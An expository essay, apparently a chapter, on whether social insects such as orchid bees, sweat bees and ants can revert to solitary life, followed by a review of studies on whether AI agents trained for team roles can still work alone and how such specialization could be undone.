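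Orchid bees may have crossed back over the point of no return. They are corbiculate bees, like honey bees, bumblebees and stingless bees, but most are solitary or share a nest without a worker caste. Cardinal and Danforth (2011), in *The Antiquity and Evolutionary History of Social Behavior in Bees*, conclude that eusociality evolved once in the common ancestor of corbiculate bees, at least 87 million years ago, and that orchid bees lost it. That loss would cross the point of no return only if the ancestor had permanent castes, rather than flexible helpers like those of sweat bees. Current family trees place orchid bees closest to honey bees, with bumblebees and stingless bees as another pair. Castes could have evolved once and disappeared in orchid bees, or evolved separately in honey bees and in the ancestor of the other pair. Both histories need two changes, so the tree alone can't show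 which is correct.

Chenoweth and colleagues point to many ant species that have lost the queen caste and in which every female can mate and reproduce. This is hard to reconcile with Boomsma and Gawne's claim that no loss of a caste has restored totipotency. Yet none of these species has become solitary, so an inability to mate cannot be what keeps them in colonies.

### Whether workers have to be sterile

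Bernadou and colleagues (2021), in *Major Evolutionary Transitions in Social Insects, the Importance of Worker Sterility*, set a stricter standard. They count a colony as a new kind of individual only if its workers have no ovaries or no longer use them to reproduce. Such workers can pass on their genes only by helping relatives, so they have no reason to compete with the queen over who breeds. Few insects qualify, and the clearest cases are the higher termites and several genera of ants, including *Pheidole*. Honey bees don't qualify because their workers can still produce males.

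Bernadou and colleagues argue that totipotency is a poor criterion because biologists had bees, ants and wasps in mind when they chose it. In many lower termites, workers can never become the winged adults that found new colonies, so they are not totipotent. Yet they often breed inside the nest where they were born. A worker can therefore lose totipotency and still be able to reproduce.

The disagreement is partly about what a major transition is. Bernadou and colleagues require members' fitness to transfer completely to the colony, an idea that Doulcier and colleagues reject for cells. For reversion, it is more useful to ask what a worker could do if she left. A honey bee worker that lays male eggs may compete with her queen, but like a sterile ant, she cannot found a solitary lineage. Mating ability is therefore a better guide than sterility to whether workers could leave, although sterility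 is more informative about conflict within the colony.

Worker sterility may still make colony life harder to lose. Bernadou and colleagues report that a queen of the termite *Macrotermes*, whose workers are sterile, can live for more than 20 years and lay 20,000 eggs a day. A female without workers could not feed that many young.

### Juvenile hormone in sweat bees

Because sweat bees have both gained and lost eusociality, biologists can look for genes involved in each change. Jones and colleagues compared the genomes of 19 bee species, covering both origins of eusociality and six of the losses. They looked for genes whose proteins had changed unusually fast when eusociality arose, a sign that selection favored the changes. They also looked for genes on which selection had weakened when eusociality disappeared.

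Selection had weakened on 443 genes across the six lineages that became solitary. Four genes showed both favored changes at each origin and weaker selection after the losses, about nine times as many as expected by chance. Two of the four, *apolipoprotein* and *hexamerin110*, encode the main proteins that carry juvenile hormone, which helps control development and reproduction. Both proteins are pleiotropic, since they also help store or transport fats.

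Juvenile hormone affects so many traits that a large change in it could disrupt much of an insect's life. But a change in one of its carriers might alter how much hormone reaches one organ while disturbing the others less. In the brain, the cells that form the blood-brain barrier are the main ones that express the *apolipoprotein* gene. Jones and colleagues also found more juvenile hormone in the brains of breeding females from eusocial species than in those of solitary females. They suggest that changes in how the hormone travels may be responsible, but they did not alter the carriers to see whether behavior changed.

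Jones and colleagues interpret the weaker selection as evidence that these genes involve tradeoffs between social and solitary life. If so, the carriers could be part of a type 1 ratchet. But if the social versions seriously harmed bees nesting alone, selection should have favored new changes to correct the harm when lineages became solitary. They found no gene with signs of such selection in all six lineages. Selection may instead have weakened because the proteins became less important. This evidence is limited, because each lineage could have corrected the problem through different genes, and lineages that failed to correct it may have died out.

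The results also suggest that a ratchet could work in the other direction. Selection was especially likely to be weaker on younger genes after eusociality disappeared. If genes that support colony life decay in solitary bees, social living may be harder for the bees' descendants to evolve again.

### Age and the number of origins

The lineages with permanent castes are also very old, so they have had more time to acquire other adaptations that might keep their colonies together. Comparing them with bees that lack such castes helps separate the effect of the castes from that of the other adaptations.

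| Group | Age of social life (million years) | Inferred returns to solitary life | Can workers or helpers reproduce alone? | Where the young develop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweat bees | 20–35 | Up to 12 | Yes | Sealed cells |
| Carpenter bees | About 100 | At least 4 | Yes | Sealed cells |
| Allodapine bees | At least 40 | None | Yes, in nearly all species | Open tunnels |
| Corbiculate bees | About 87 | 1, in orchid bees | No | Varies |
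| Ants | More than 110 | None | Not in most species | Open chambers |

Carpenter bees suggest that a long history of social life does not by itself prevent a return to solitary life. Rehan and colleagues infer that the bees' ancestors were already social about 100 million years ago, in nests of at most about three females and without a worker caste. Some lineages descended from them have since become solitary again, at least four times. The true number is probably higher, because nobody has studied the nests of most species.

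Allodapines belong to the same subfamily as carpenter bees, and their females are generally just as capable of nesting alone. Unlike carpenter bees, they raise their young in open nests, and none are known to have returned to solitary living. This supports Chenoweth and colleagues' explanation, but all allodapines inherited open nests from one ancestor, so they count as a single case.

The evidence about castes has the same weakness, because Boomsma and Gawne's four groups provide only about four independent tests. If castes had no effect, and each group had a one in two chance of producing a solitary lineage that survived to the present, the chance that none of the four would have done so is one in 16. That would be suggestive but far from conclusive, and orchid bees might be an exception.

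### Queens that start alone

Most ant queens start their colonies alone, though their workers could not. Many seal themselves in and raise the first young on their bodies' reserves. In some species, the queen instead leaves the nest to hunt and feeds her first brood until they are adults. Chenoweth and colleagues cite these queens as evidence that ants have kept the basic skills of solitary parenthood.

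A queen that founds a nest alone is not yet living a solitary life, because her first daughters are usually workers that cannot found nests of their own. To start a solitary lineage, she would have to raise daughters that could mate and disperse. Queens are often much larger than workers, so each of these daughters might need far more food than a lone mother could collect. She would also have to leave her young unguarded while she foraged, the same danger that seems to keep allodapines together.

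A test of whether ants can live alone has to include queens and last until their daughters reproduce. Testing only workers would make the lineage look more dependent on the colony than it is, and stopping when the first brood matures would make it look less dependent. Ants whose queens forage for their first brood should be the closest to solitary life, because selection still maintains the skills this requires every generation. Honey bees should be much further from it, even though their workers can lay eggs, because neither a queen nor a worker can found a nest alone.

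## Whether AI agents trained for team roles can still work alone

Most AI agents are now language models that carry out tasks, often with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A role-specialized agent has instructions or training that fit it to one part of a team's work, such as writing tests for programs that another agent writes. Its role may be no more than a sentence it reads before starting work, unlike that of a grown worker ant, which cannot become a queen. How well the agent would work alone depends partly on how it got the role.

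### Instructions, training and partners

The simplest way to give an agent a role is to describe it in the agent's instructions. This does not change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. An agent told to write only tests may never write a program, even when it is working alone and the task requires one, but deleting the instruction solves the problem.

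Role instructions can also have little effect. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) had copies of LLaMA-3 debate competition math problems. The copies solved 51.6% without role labels and 50.8% when each was told it was a solver or a critic. Training them for those roles raised the score to 57.4%.

That further training, called fine-tuning, is the second way to give an agent a role, and it changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The same weights support many skills, so adjusting them for one task can damage others, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Unlike unused genes, which decay under relaxed selection, an unused skill does not fade while the weights stay fixed, and they change only when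 someone trains the model.

The third way is joint training, in which agents practice together and learn from the team's results. Joint training usually changes the weights too, so it can cause forgetting, but it can also make an agent dependent on its partners' habits. A programming agent might stop checking its work because the testing agent always catches the mistakes, or the two might settle on a shorthand that no other agent understands. Such an agent could keep every skill it started with and still fail alone, like Goldsby and colleagues' digital organisms that waited for messages from absent neighbors.

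### How much narrow training erodes other skills

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, forgot under reinforcement learning and under supervised fine-tuning. They trained it on math, science questions or the use of software tools, with dozens of settings, and tested the results on six unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, scores on those benchmarks hardly changed as the model improved at its new task. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by lowering scores on the benchmarks. In math, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with sharp drops on the benchmarks.

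Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the model. Many ways of answering can solve a task equally well. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the model's original behavior. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model toward the answers in the training examples, which may be far from that behavior.

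The researchers measured how far training moved a model from its original behavior using KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and trained models give to possible responses on the new task. It explained about 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, the researchers also worked out which correct labels would keep the model closest to its original behavior. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The training method therefore seems to matter mainly because it affects how far the model moves.

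Later work mostly agrees that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning caused negligible loss of instruction-following ability. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning's advantage comes from training on the model's own outputs, and that smaller training steps reduce forgetting in supervised fine-tuning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that supervised training taught a new task faster than reinforcement learning but disrupted more of the model's internal circuits. It also found that KL divergence does not fully predict forgetting.

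Some apparent forgetting is a change in how a model answers. *InstructReplay* (2026) describes fine-tuning three models on 9,600 factual questions with short answers. Scores on benchmarks that require written answers fell by 35 points on average, but scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, changed by no more than three points. On one set of reasoning problems, the scoring program could not extract an answer from 45% of responses, up from 6%. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the original models' responses to general instructions averaged about 340. The models had learned to answer briefly, which hurt their scores on tasks that needed longer responses. Much of what they seemed to have forgotten may have been intact, like genes that a cell has silenced but not damaged.

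Larger models seem to lose less of their existing ability when fine-tuned. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models of several sizes on data about human cognition made formal planning significantly worse in six of eight models, while scores on the tasks most like the training data hardly changed. The tradeoff between new and old abilities was harder for the smaller models. If this holds for team roles, the risk of forgetting is greatest for a small model that learns its role by imitating transcripts and lowest for a large model trained by reinforcement learning.

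### Testing team-trained agents alone

The clearest test so far found no loss in solo performance. In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small model, Phi-3, to debate a question over three rounds and revise their answers. They then gave the trained agents the same kinds of question with no debate to read.

| Accuracy when working alone | Original model | Trained for round two | Trained for round three |
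|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math problems) | 60.9% | 60.4% | 61.1% |
| ANLI (judging whether one statement follows from another) | 45.1% | 45.8% | 45.3% |

The test sets had only 1,319 math problems and 1,200 ANLI questions, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. Training still made the agents better at debating. Accuracy rose from round to round in the trained teams but not in the untrained ones.

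This was an easy case, because every debater did much the same job and the training penalized agents for straying from the original model. Park and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on 1,280 of the best debates between untrained models, and accuracy in the second and third rounds fell about 11 points below the original model's. They did not report how the fine-tuned agents did alone, but this is the version where the forgetting experiments would lead us to expect a loss of solo ability.

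The agents in *MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had more distinct roles. A generator answered a question, a verifier criticized the answer and a refiner wrote the final version. All three began as untrained copies of Llama 3.1 8B. For each training question, the researchers sampled three answers, three criticisms of each answer and three revisions after each criticism, which made 27 final answers. They rated each answer and criticism by how often it led to a correct result, and used these ratings to train each role separately. The scores below are the percentage of questions answered correctly by majority vote over three attempts.

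| | MATH (competition problems) | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 52.50 | 75.75 | 86.75 |
| Trained generator alone | 54.00 | 78.75 | 84.75 |
| Untrained team | 53.50 | 79.00 | 87.00 |
| Trained team, untrained generator | 54.25 | 78.75 | 87.00 |
| Trained team, untrained verifier | 54.50 | 76.75 | 85.75 |
| Trained team, untrained refiner | 55.25 | 75.50 | 86.25 |
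| Fully trained team | 57.25 | 81.50 | 90.50 |

The trained generator did slightly better alone than the original model on two benchmarks and slightly worse on the third. Repeated runs often varied by two points or more, so there is no clear sign of loss. But the generator answers questions from scratch in the team, just as it would alone. The verifier and refiner, whose roles differ more from solo work, were not tested alone.

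Replacing any one trained agent with an untrained one eliminated essentially the whole average gain. This more likely happened because the process needs all three steps to go well than because the agents depended on familiar partners. They had learned from the outputs of untrained copies, so an untrained partner was the kind they knew best. Swapping in a weaker partner therefore can't show how much an agent relies on a familiar one.

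Subramaniam and colleagues trained solvers on those of their own first answers that matched the team's majority answer, and critics on debates that ended in that answer. After one round of training, a team based on Phi-3 solved 58.8% of the competition problems, compared with 45.6% for the original model alone. After five rounds, the team solved 66.0%. The researchers scored the team as a whole and did not test a team-trained agent alone or with new partners. They found that the agents' responses differed more from the original model's with each round, and that critics' responses generally differed more than solvers'. By Shenfeld and colleagues' account, the critics should therefore have forgotten more, so they would be the ones to test first.

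### When roles depend on each other

Joint training matters most when agents do different jobs and respond to each other's work. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two agents to find paths through a 10-by-10 grid. One wrote and ran code to search for a route, and the other checked the result and chose the moves. Before training, the underlying model, Qwen3 1.7B, solved 5% of the problems alone. Agents trained separately solved 11% and 14.5% alone, and 16% as a pair. A pair trained together solved 96%.

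When Zhao and colleagues made the jointly trained agents swap roles, the score fell to 6%, below the 10% that an untrained pair had solved, so neither agent's training helped in the other's role. This shows strong specialization, but it doesn't show whether either agent could work alone. Both were in the wrong role at once, and either one could have caused the team to fail. The agent that wrote the search code might have done well alone if the researchers had let it act on its own results.

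The agents also solved 96% when they shared a single set of weights, trained on both roles and switched between them by instructions. An agent built this way has practiced every part of the task, so it should be better able to work alone. Developers may still prefer separate weights when the jobs differ more. In programming, separate weights did about three points better on average with the same model. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports that shared weights helped early in training, but separate weights overtook them as the search agent and the answer-writing agent became more specialized. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes how agents that share weights collapse into identical behavior.

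An agent can also gain less from team training than from training alone. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, trained 36 teams on math and programming problems, using three kinds of team and three sizes of Qwen3. They graded each solution-writing agent on its own answers and compared it with the same model trained alone. On math, the team-trained agents did worse in every case. Teamwork was not the only cause, because in one follow-up experiment a generator trained without a team also ended up behind. Each team trained only once, so small differences are unreliable.

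One of these teams shows how a solo score can mislead. A generator wrote an answer, and an evaluator could send it back for another try. The evaluator learned to return answers that hit the length limit before they were finished. The generator learned to finish its first attempt mainly when that attempt was likely to be right, and to complete the others later, so it looks like a weak problem-solver when judged on its first attempt alone. It depended on getting another turn, but hardly at all on the trained evaluator. In the two larger models, a fixed rule that returned every unfinished answer worked about as well.

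Zeng and colleagues found that in two of the three kinds of team, copies of a model that had trained alone could fill every role and match or beat the team-trained agents. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite: agents that trained separately scored 16%, and those that trained together scored 96%. The results probably differ because the tasks do. Three agents that answer the same question and pool their answers need little from one another, but an agent that acts on the output of its partner's code has to learn what that output means.

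### Agents that fail with strangers

Game-playing agents had a known problem of depending on familiar partners before anyone trained language models in teams. These agents usually learned through self-play, practicing with copies of themselves or with the same partners throughout. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only limited hints. Agents that practice together can develop a private code for those hints. Hu and colleagues reported in 2020 that such agents scored far worse in cross-play, where separately trained agents play together. Their remedy, other-play, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary choices between equivalent options.

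Partners can also fall into a division of labor that nobody assigned. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, trained pairs of agents in a simplified version of the kitchen game Overcooked. Both agents received a reward for putting onions in a pot, but each was penalized for its own movements. Under a standard training method, one agent always did the work while the other avoided moving. Two idle agents from different pairs achieved little together.

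Qu and colleagues largely fixed this by having each agent practice against an adversary that imitated its partner but deviated in harmful ways, so an agent that left everything to its partner did badly in training. In Overcooked, the idleness disappeared and scores with new partners held up. In a game of tag, the method slightly lowered scores in training but made the agents much more reliable with new partners.

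They then used it to train language models that debated math problems in pairs. When agents of different sizes that had not trained together were paired, the share of problems both answered correctly rose from 71.1% under ordinary joint training to 84.8% for one pairing, and by about two to four points for the other five. These results show that a better training method can avoid some failures with unfamiliar partners, but not how the agents would have compared with models that had never trained in a team.

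Language models that have not trained together have no private conventions to lose. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports that Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points in Hanabi with copies of itself, while o4-mini averaged 11.3. When Grok 3 Mini joined teams of o4-mini, the mixed teams tended to score between those averages. This evidence is preliminary and covers only one pair of models, but it differs from the collapse in the older agents.

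Even so, capable models can be poor at working with strangers. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a game in which one player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and the other, Bob, has to guess which it is. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, but the players have not agreed on what it means. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal, which guarantees the pair a total of 5. If Bob always guesses and reads the light correctly with probability *p*, the pair scores 20*p* − 10 on average. Using the light is therefore better than removing the wall only if *p* is above 0.75, and with no agreed code *p* is about 0.5.

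Pairs of different models generally scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", so it did well with a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 took the same signal to mean "dog" and treated that reading as the natural one. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of games instead of 75%, although it had no consistent code to share with the copy. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the safe option. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2. Giving all the agents the same written principles for coordination improved their scores.

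None of those agents had trained with a particular partner for the game. A team-trained agent that fails with strangers may therefore be no worse at working with them than the model it was trained from, so a fair test has to measure both. This matters in practice because, as *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) points out, joint training assumes a fixed team, while agents that meet on a network often belong to different owners.

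### A complete solo test

None of the five role-training experiments measured everything needed to tell whether an agent had become dependent on its team. A complete test would score the agent alone before and after team training, score it with its own team and with new partners, and measure how much retraining it needed to recover. It would also have to distinguish a lost skill from a missing tool or missing information.

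Suppose a team consists of a planner, a programmer and a tester. The planner has the customer's specification, and the tester has the tool that runs code. Researchers want to know whether the programmer can still work alone. They test both the programmer and the original model on 1,000 tasks under each condition below. In the team conditions, they change only the programmer, so both versions work with the same partners. All the numbers are invented.

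| Condition | Original model | Team-trained programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with the role instructions | 30% | 14% |
| Alone, told to do the whole task | 50% | 32% |
| Alone, told to do the whole task, with the specification and code-running tool | 60% | 52% |
| With the programmer's training partners | 62% | 80% |
| With new partners | 62% | 68% |

The trained agent scores 80% in its team and 14% alone, but at most eight points of that 66-point gap could be lost skill. Changing the instructions raises its solo score by 18 points, and supplying the specification and tool adds another 20, bringing it to 52%. The original model scores 60% under the same conditions. Some of the remaining eight-point difference might come from shorter answers or a habit of leaving work for a second turn, so the researchers should also ask for full answers and allow as many attempts as the team gets.

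The last two rows measure dependence on familiar partners. The original model does equally well with familiar and new partners, so the new ones are no harder to work with. Training adds 18 points with familiar partners but only six with new ones, so two-thirds of the gain doesn't carry over to new partners. An agent could depend on familiar partners in this way without having lost any ability to work alone.

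The researchers could test whether team training erased the skill behind the eight-point loss by retraining the programmer on complete tasks. Suppose it returns to 60% after 200 practice tasks, while an earlier version of the model, which has only learned enough to score 52%, needs 5,000 to reach 60%. Then the programmer probably still had the skill after team training. If both needed 5,000, team training had probably erased it.

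The researchers should then test the retrained agent in its team again, because it may have regained the ability to work alone by losing its specialty. *HyperRepair* (2026) describes a similar test for models fine-tuned in 12 subject areas. It measures each model's performance in its specialty and on 15 general benchmarks, and leaves the specialist training active during the repair.

The number and choice of tasks matter too. An eight-point difference is more than three times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) with 1,000 tasks per condition, but barely larger than it with 100. Some of the tasks should also require skills that the role never used. Park et al. and Motwani et al. tested their agents alone on the kinds of question they had trained on, where forgetting is least likely to show.

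## Whether specialization in AI teams can be undone

A wild lineage of cells can return to solitary life only by changing its current genomes, because its ancestors are gone and no copies of them were saved. A developer who saved an agent's weights before team training can restore the earlier agent by loading them. A laboratory that froze its ancestral yeast can likewise thaw it, so the difference depends on whether a copy was saved rather than on what the agent is made of.

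Developers can also undo specialization by retraining an agent on complete tasks, giving its job to a general model, or training one model to do the whole team's work.

### Reloading saved weights

Reloading an earlier version of a model requires its weights, which developers often don't keep. *Agentic-OPD* (Bian, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard practice in reinforcement learning as keeping the version that scores best in validation and discarding the rest. For small models, saving storage is a poor reason to discard versions. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a three-billion-parameter model take up about six gigabytes, so 100 versions would fit on a one-terabyte drive.

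Customers who use a model through its maker's servers usually can't keep a copy of its weights. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) had to leave Claude Sonnet 3.7 out of two of the six benchmarks in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* because Anthropic withdrew the model in February 2026.

A model's weights may not be enough to restore an agent. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) treats an agent as a model, its reusable materials and the software that runs it (the harness). It cites evidence that changing the harness can substantially change an agent's behavior even when the model stays the same. A developer who wants the old agent back should therefore keep its instructions, tools and harness along with the weights.

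An agent restored to its earlier weights lacks everything it learned later, including its team skills. But the developer can copy weights, and so can run the old version alone and the new one in the team, whereas a single cell can't live both on its own and as part of a body.

Bian and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of old and new versions of a model, but they worked with single agents, not teams. They trained a small model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia and saved 100 versions during training. The last version answered 2,808 of the validation questions correctly, while 4,553 were each answered correctly by at least three versions. This gap probably overstates what the model forgot, because small changes in the weights can flip a borderline answer. If each version had an independent 5% chance of answering a question correctly, at least three of the 100 would do so 88%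 of the time.

In the main experiments, the best version learned from its earlier versions through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. The teacher at each stage was the earlier version that could solve the most problems the student still missed. The student learned only from its failed attempts at problems where the teacher did better. Average scores on seven question-answering benchmarks rose by 2.6 to 7.4 points, depending on the model. But recovering old skills could damage current ones. In one run, the student regained the ability to answer 60 of 2,000 questions but lost the ability to answer 45 others. The training fitted on one machine with eight processors, but running and scoring the old versions required extra computation.

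### Retraining or replacing an agent

A developer without the old weights can retrain the agent on complete tasks. Training adjusts many weights at once in whatever direction improves the score, so the developer doesn't need to know which ones to change. By contrast, a cell lineage that needs two specific repairs may go billions of generations before it gets both.

To retrain a specialized agent to work alone, the developer needs complete tasks and a way to grade the results. A company that has long divided its work among agents may have thousands of plans, programs and test reports, but few examples of one agent doing the whole job. Retraining can also make the agent lose its specialty, though the developer can preserve it by keeping a copy of the specialized version.

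If a general model can do the whole job, the developer may need to keep only a description of the job and access to the tools, not the old agent. This replaces the specialized agent without reversing its specialization, since the agent remains as dependent as before. Similarly, a solitary wasp that displaced an ant colony would not make the ants solitary. The distinction may not matter to a company that only wants the work done.

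A general model may cost more to run than the specialists and lacks what they learned. In Bian and colleagues' search tests, a four-billion-parameter model trained for the task averaged 50.4%, while GPT-5.6, a far more capable general model, averaged 25.4%. The scoring accepted only exact matches, so it could reject a correct answer inside a longer sentence. Bian and colleagues caution that the scores reflect fit to the test's format more than general ability. A company whose software expects short answers could have the same problem until someone changed the model's instructions.

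### Distilling a team into one model

In *Chain-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained single models to do the work of whole teams. They ran an existing team called OAgents, recorded which agent acted at each step and what it produced, and turned the successful runs into continuous transcripts. For web research, they used 7,607 transcripts for imitation and 10,427 further questions for reinforcement learning.

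The resulting model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 55.3% on GAIA, a test of multistep research, compared with 58.3% for OAgents. That gap amounts to three of the test's 103 questions. The model also came close on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information online (11.1% against 13.7%), and on the academic exam HLE (18.0% against 20.2%). *Chain-of-Agents* also reports that the single model used 84.6% fewer tokens than a traditional team, though this comparison covered only ten tasks. The scores show that one trained model can reproduce most of a team's performance, but they don't isolate the effect of teamwork, because OAgents ran on a different model, GPT-4.1.

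In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model criticize one another's reasoning, then distilled these debates into single models. The distilled models did 4.8% better than an ordinary single agent and slightly worse than the debating team. On average, they gained 4% to 6% on the kinds of question they had trained on but only 1% to 3% on others.

Distillation is easiest while the team still works, because developers need its transcripts to train the new model. Like a general model, the distilled model replaces the team but leaves its original members unchanged, so none of them becomes independent.

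### One agent in every role

Specialization can be undone without retraining if all the team's members are copies of one model with different instructions, because a single copy can follow each set of instructions in turn. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that the two arrangements produce the same distribution of transcripts under certain conditions. Each step must use the same context, the tools must behave predictably, and the choice of who acts next must depend only on the visible record. The text generation must be deterministic or use the same random numbers.

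A single agent can process fewer tokens than a team because it reuses its computations for text it has already read. Suppose a task description has 1,000 tokens and three agents each add 500. If each agent reads everything that came before, they process 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens, or 4,500 in total. A single agent reads the description once and then only the first two additions, for a total of 2,000. In tests that included programming, math and travel planning, single agents performed about as well as teams built from the same model.

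Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, put all the team's roles into one request to GPT-4o-mini instead of the three or four requests the team had needed.

| Task | Team accuracy | Single-agent accuracy | Team tokens | Single-agent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 94% | 92% | 1,407 | 616 |
| HumanEval (Python programs) | 100% | 100% | 1,400 | 749 |
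| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 84% | 88% | 4,359 | 1,816 |

The HumanEval scores are less impressive than they look, because Li checked only that the programs were valid Python and not that they worked.

Li also identifies teams that a single agent cannot reproduce exactly. Their members may hold private information, generate answers independently, pursue opposing goals or run on different models. Luo and colleagues could still distill a debate because they wanted similar accuracy, not identical behavior. Large teams pose another problem. When Li gave models between 5 and 200 skills to choose from, their accuracy fell sharply past a certain number, especially if the skills resembled one another. Sorting the skills into categories helped.

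Training agents for separate roles can remove this way of undoing specialization. Once the planner and the tester have different weights, neither can simply follow the other's instructions, and the proof no longer applies. Developers can preserve the option by training one set of weights for every role, as Zhao and colleagues did with some of their path-finding agents, although separate weights work better on some tasks.

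### Teams and single agents at similar cost

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four team designs in 260 combinations of model, design and task. All used the same tools and had the same limit on total steps. The scores below are averages across models.

| Task | Single agent | Best of the four team designs |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% |
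| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

Choosing the best of four designs after seeing the results favors the teams. Across all tasks and designs, the teams scored on average 0.3% lower than a single agent, in relative terms. Because their agents had to communicate, the teams also used more tokens, which Kim and colleagues estimate at 1.6 to 6.2 times as many as a single agent for the same performance.

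Replacing the best financial team with one agent would lower the score by 45%, whereas replacing the best planning team would raise it by 64%. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another follows news about regulation. The planning task, crafting an object in Minecraft, takes a few steps in a fixed order, so the teams used up their budget discussing work that one agent could do alone.

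Kim and colleagues estimate that teams stop being worthwhile once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. If so, better models should make more teams unnecessary. The workplace tasks are an exception, and the statistical model behind the estimate explains only about 37% of the variation in performance.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule in customer service. In their team, one agent planned and talked to a simulated customer, another operated the database and other tools, and a third interpreted company policy. They ran about 7,950 conversations and based each team's token limit on how many tokens a single agent had used. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in one, scoring an average of 28 points lower in the main analysis. In two comparisons where the rule predicted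 a benefit, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

The team had a design fault, so these losses may overstate how much teamwork hurts performance. Only the database agent could see the tool descriptions, and it carried out exactly as written only about a quarter of the planner's orders to change records as a result. The planner depended on a partner for knowledge that a single agent would have had from the start. Dividing work can therefore make members need each other without making the group any better, much as some proteins came to need partners that added no new function.

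Yang and Shi also summarize studies that account for cost. Tran and Kiela found that a single agent was best or tied for best at every fixed reasoning budget except the smallest. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that automatically designed teams mostly did worse than taking the most common of five answers from a single model, even though the teams cost up to ten times as much.

When a single agent matches a team built from the same model, the team's members probably didn't need each other's abilities. The financial teams gained from dividing the work, but their members could have attempted it alone. Almost all these tests used general models that got their roles from instructions, so the agents had lost no abilities by taking on a role. The results are therefore weak evidence about agents trained for a role. Zhao and colleagues' experiment suggests that those agents do need each other, since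 pairs that trained together did far better than pairs that trained separately.

### What comes to depend on the team

Even if one agent can do a team's job, the organization around the team may not be ready for the switch. Suppose a company's AI team has a planner, a programmer and a tester. A scheduling program reads the planner's output, managers track the tester's reports, and reviewers look for problems in the messages between agents. Employees have learned which handoffs tend to go wrong. All of this is downstream of the team, in Wimsatt's sense, whether or not the programmer can work alone.

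*Chain-of-Agents* provides direct evidence that formats can make a model fail when developers move it to a new setting. A model trained only on web tasks received two unfamiliar tools, one that accepted Python code only between particular marks and another that required a precisely formatted request. The model called the right tool at the right time, but it usually got the format wrong and the task failed. A model trained on programming, where formats are strict, used unfamiliar tools correctly.

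Formats are also among the easier dependencies to fix, because a programmer can write an adapter that converts the new agent's output into the old form. An agent that plays each role in turn would produce the same kinds of plan and report as the team, so the surrounding software might not have to change. Evaluation may be harder to replace, because a company that has only graded each role separately would have to build tests of the whole job before it could tell whether one agent did it well.

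The wider claim that whole organizations become locked into AI teams is based on an analogy with generative entrenchment. There seems to be no documented case of an organization trying to replace an AI team with a single agent and finding the other changes this required too expensive.

### Abilities that people stop learning

In *Evaluating Hidden Costs of Technological Change*, Martin explains how a technology can become hard to remove because people stop learning the skills it replaces. People acquire many abilities through what Martin calls cultural scaffolding, such as apprenticeships and schooling, and can then use those abilities on their own. If most people adopt a technology that does the same job with less effort, they may stop maintaining the old ways of learning. Later generations then can't do the job without the technology. To remove it, a society would have to revive the old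 training or find another way to do the job.

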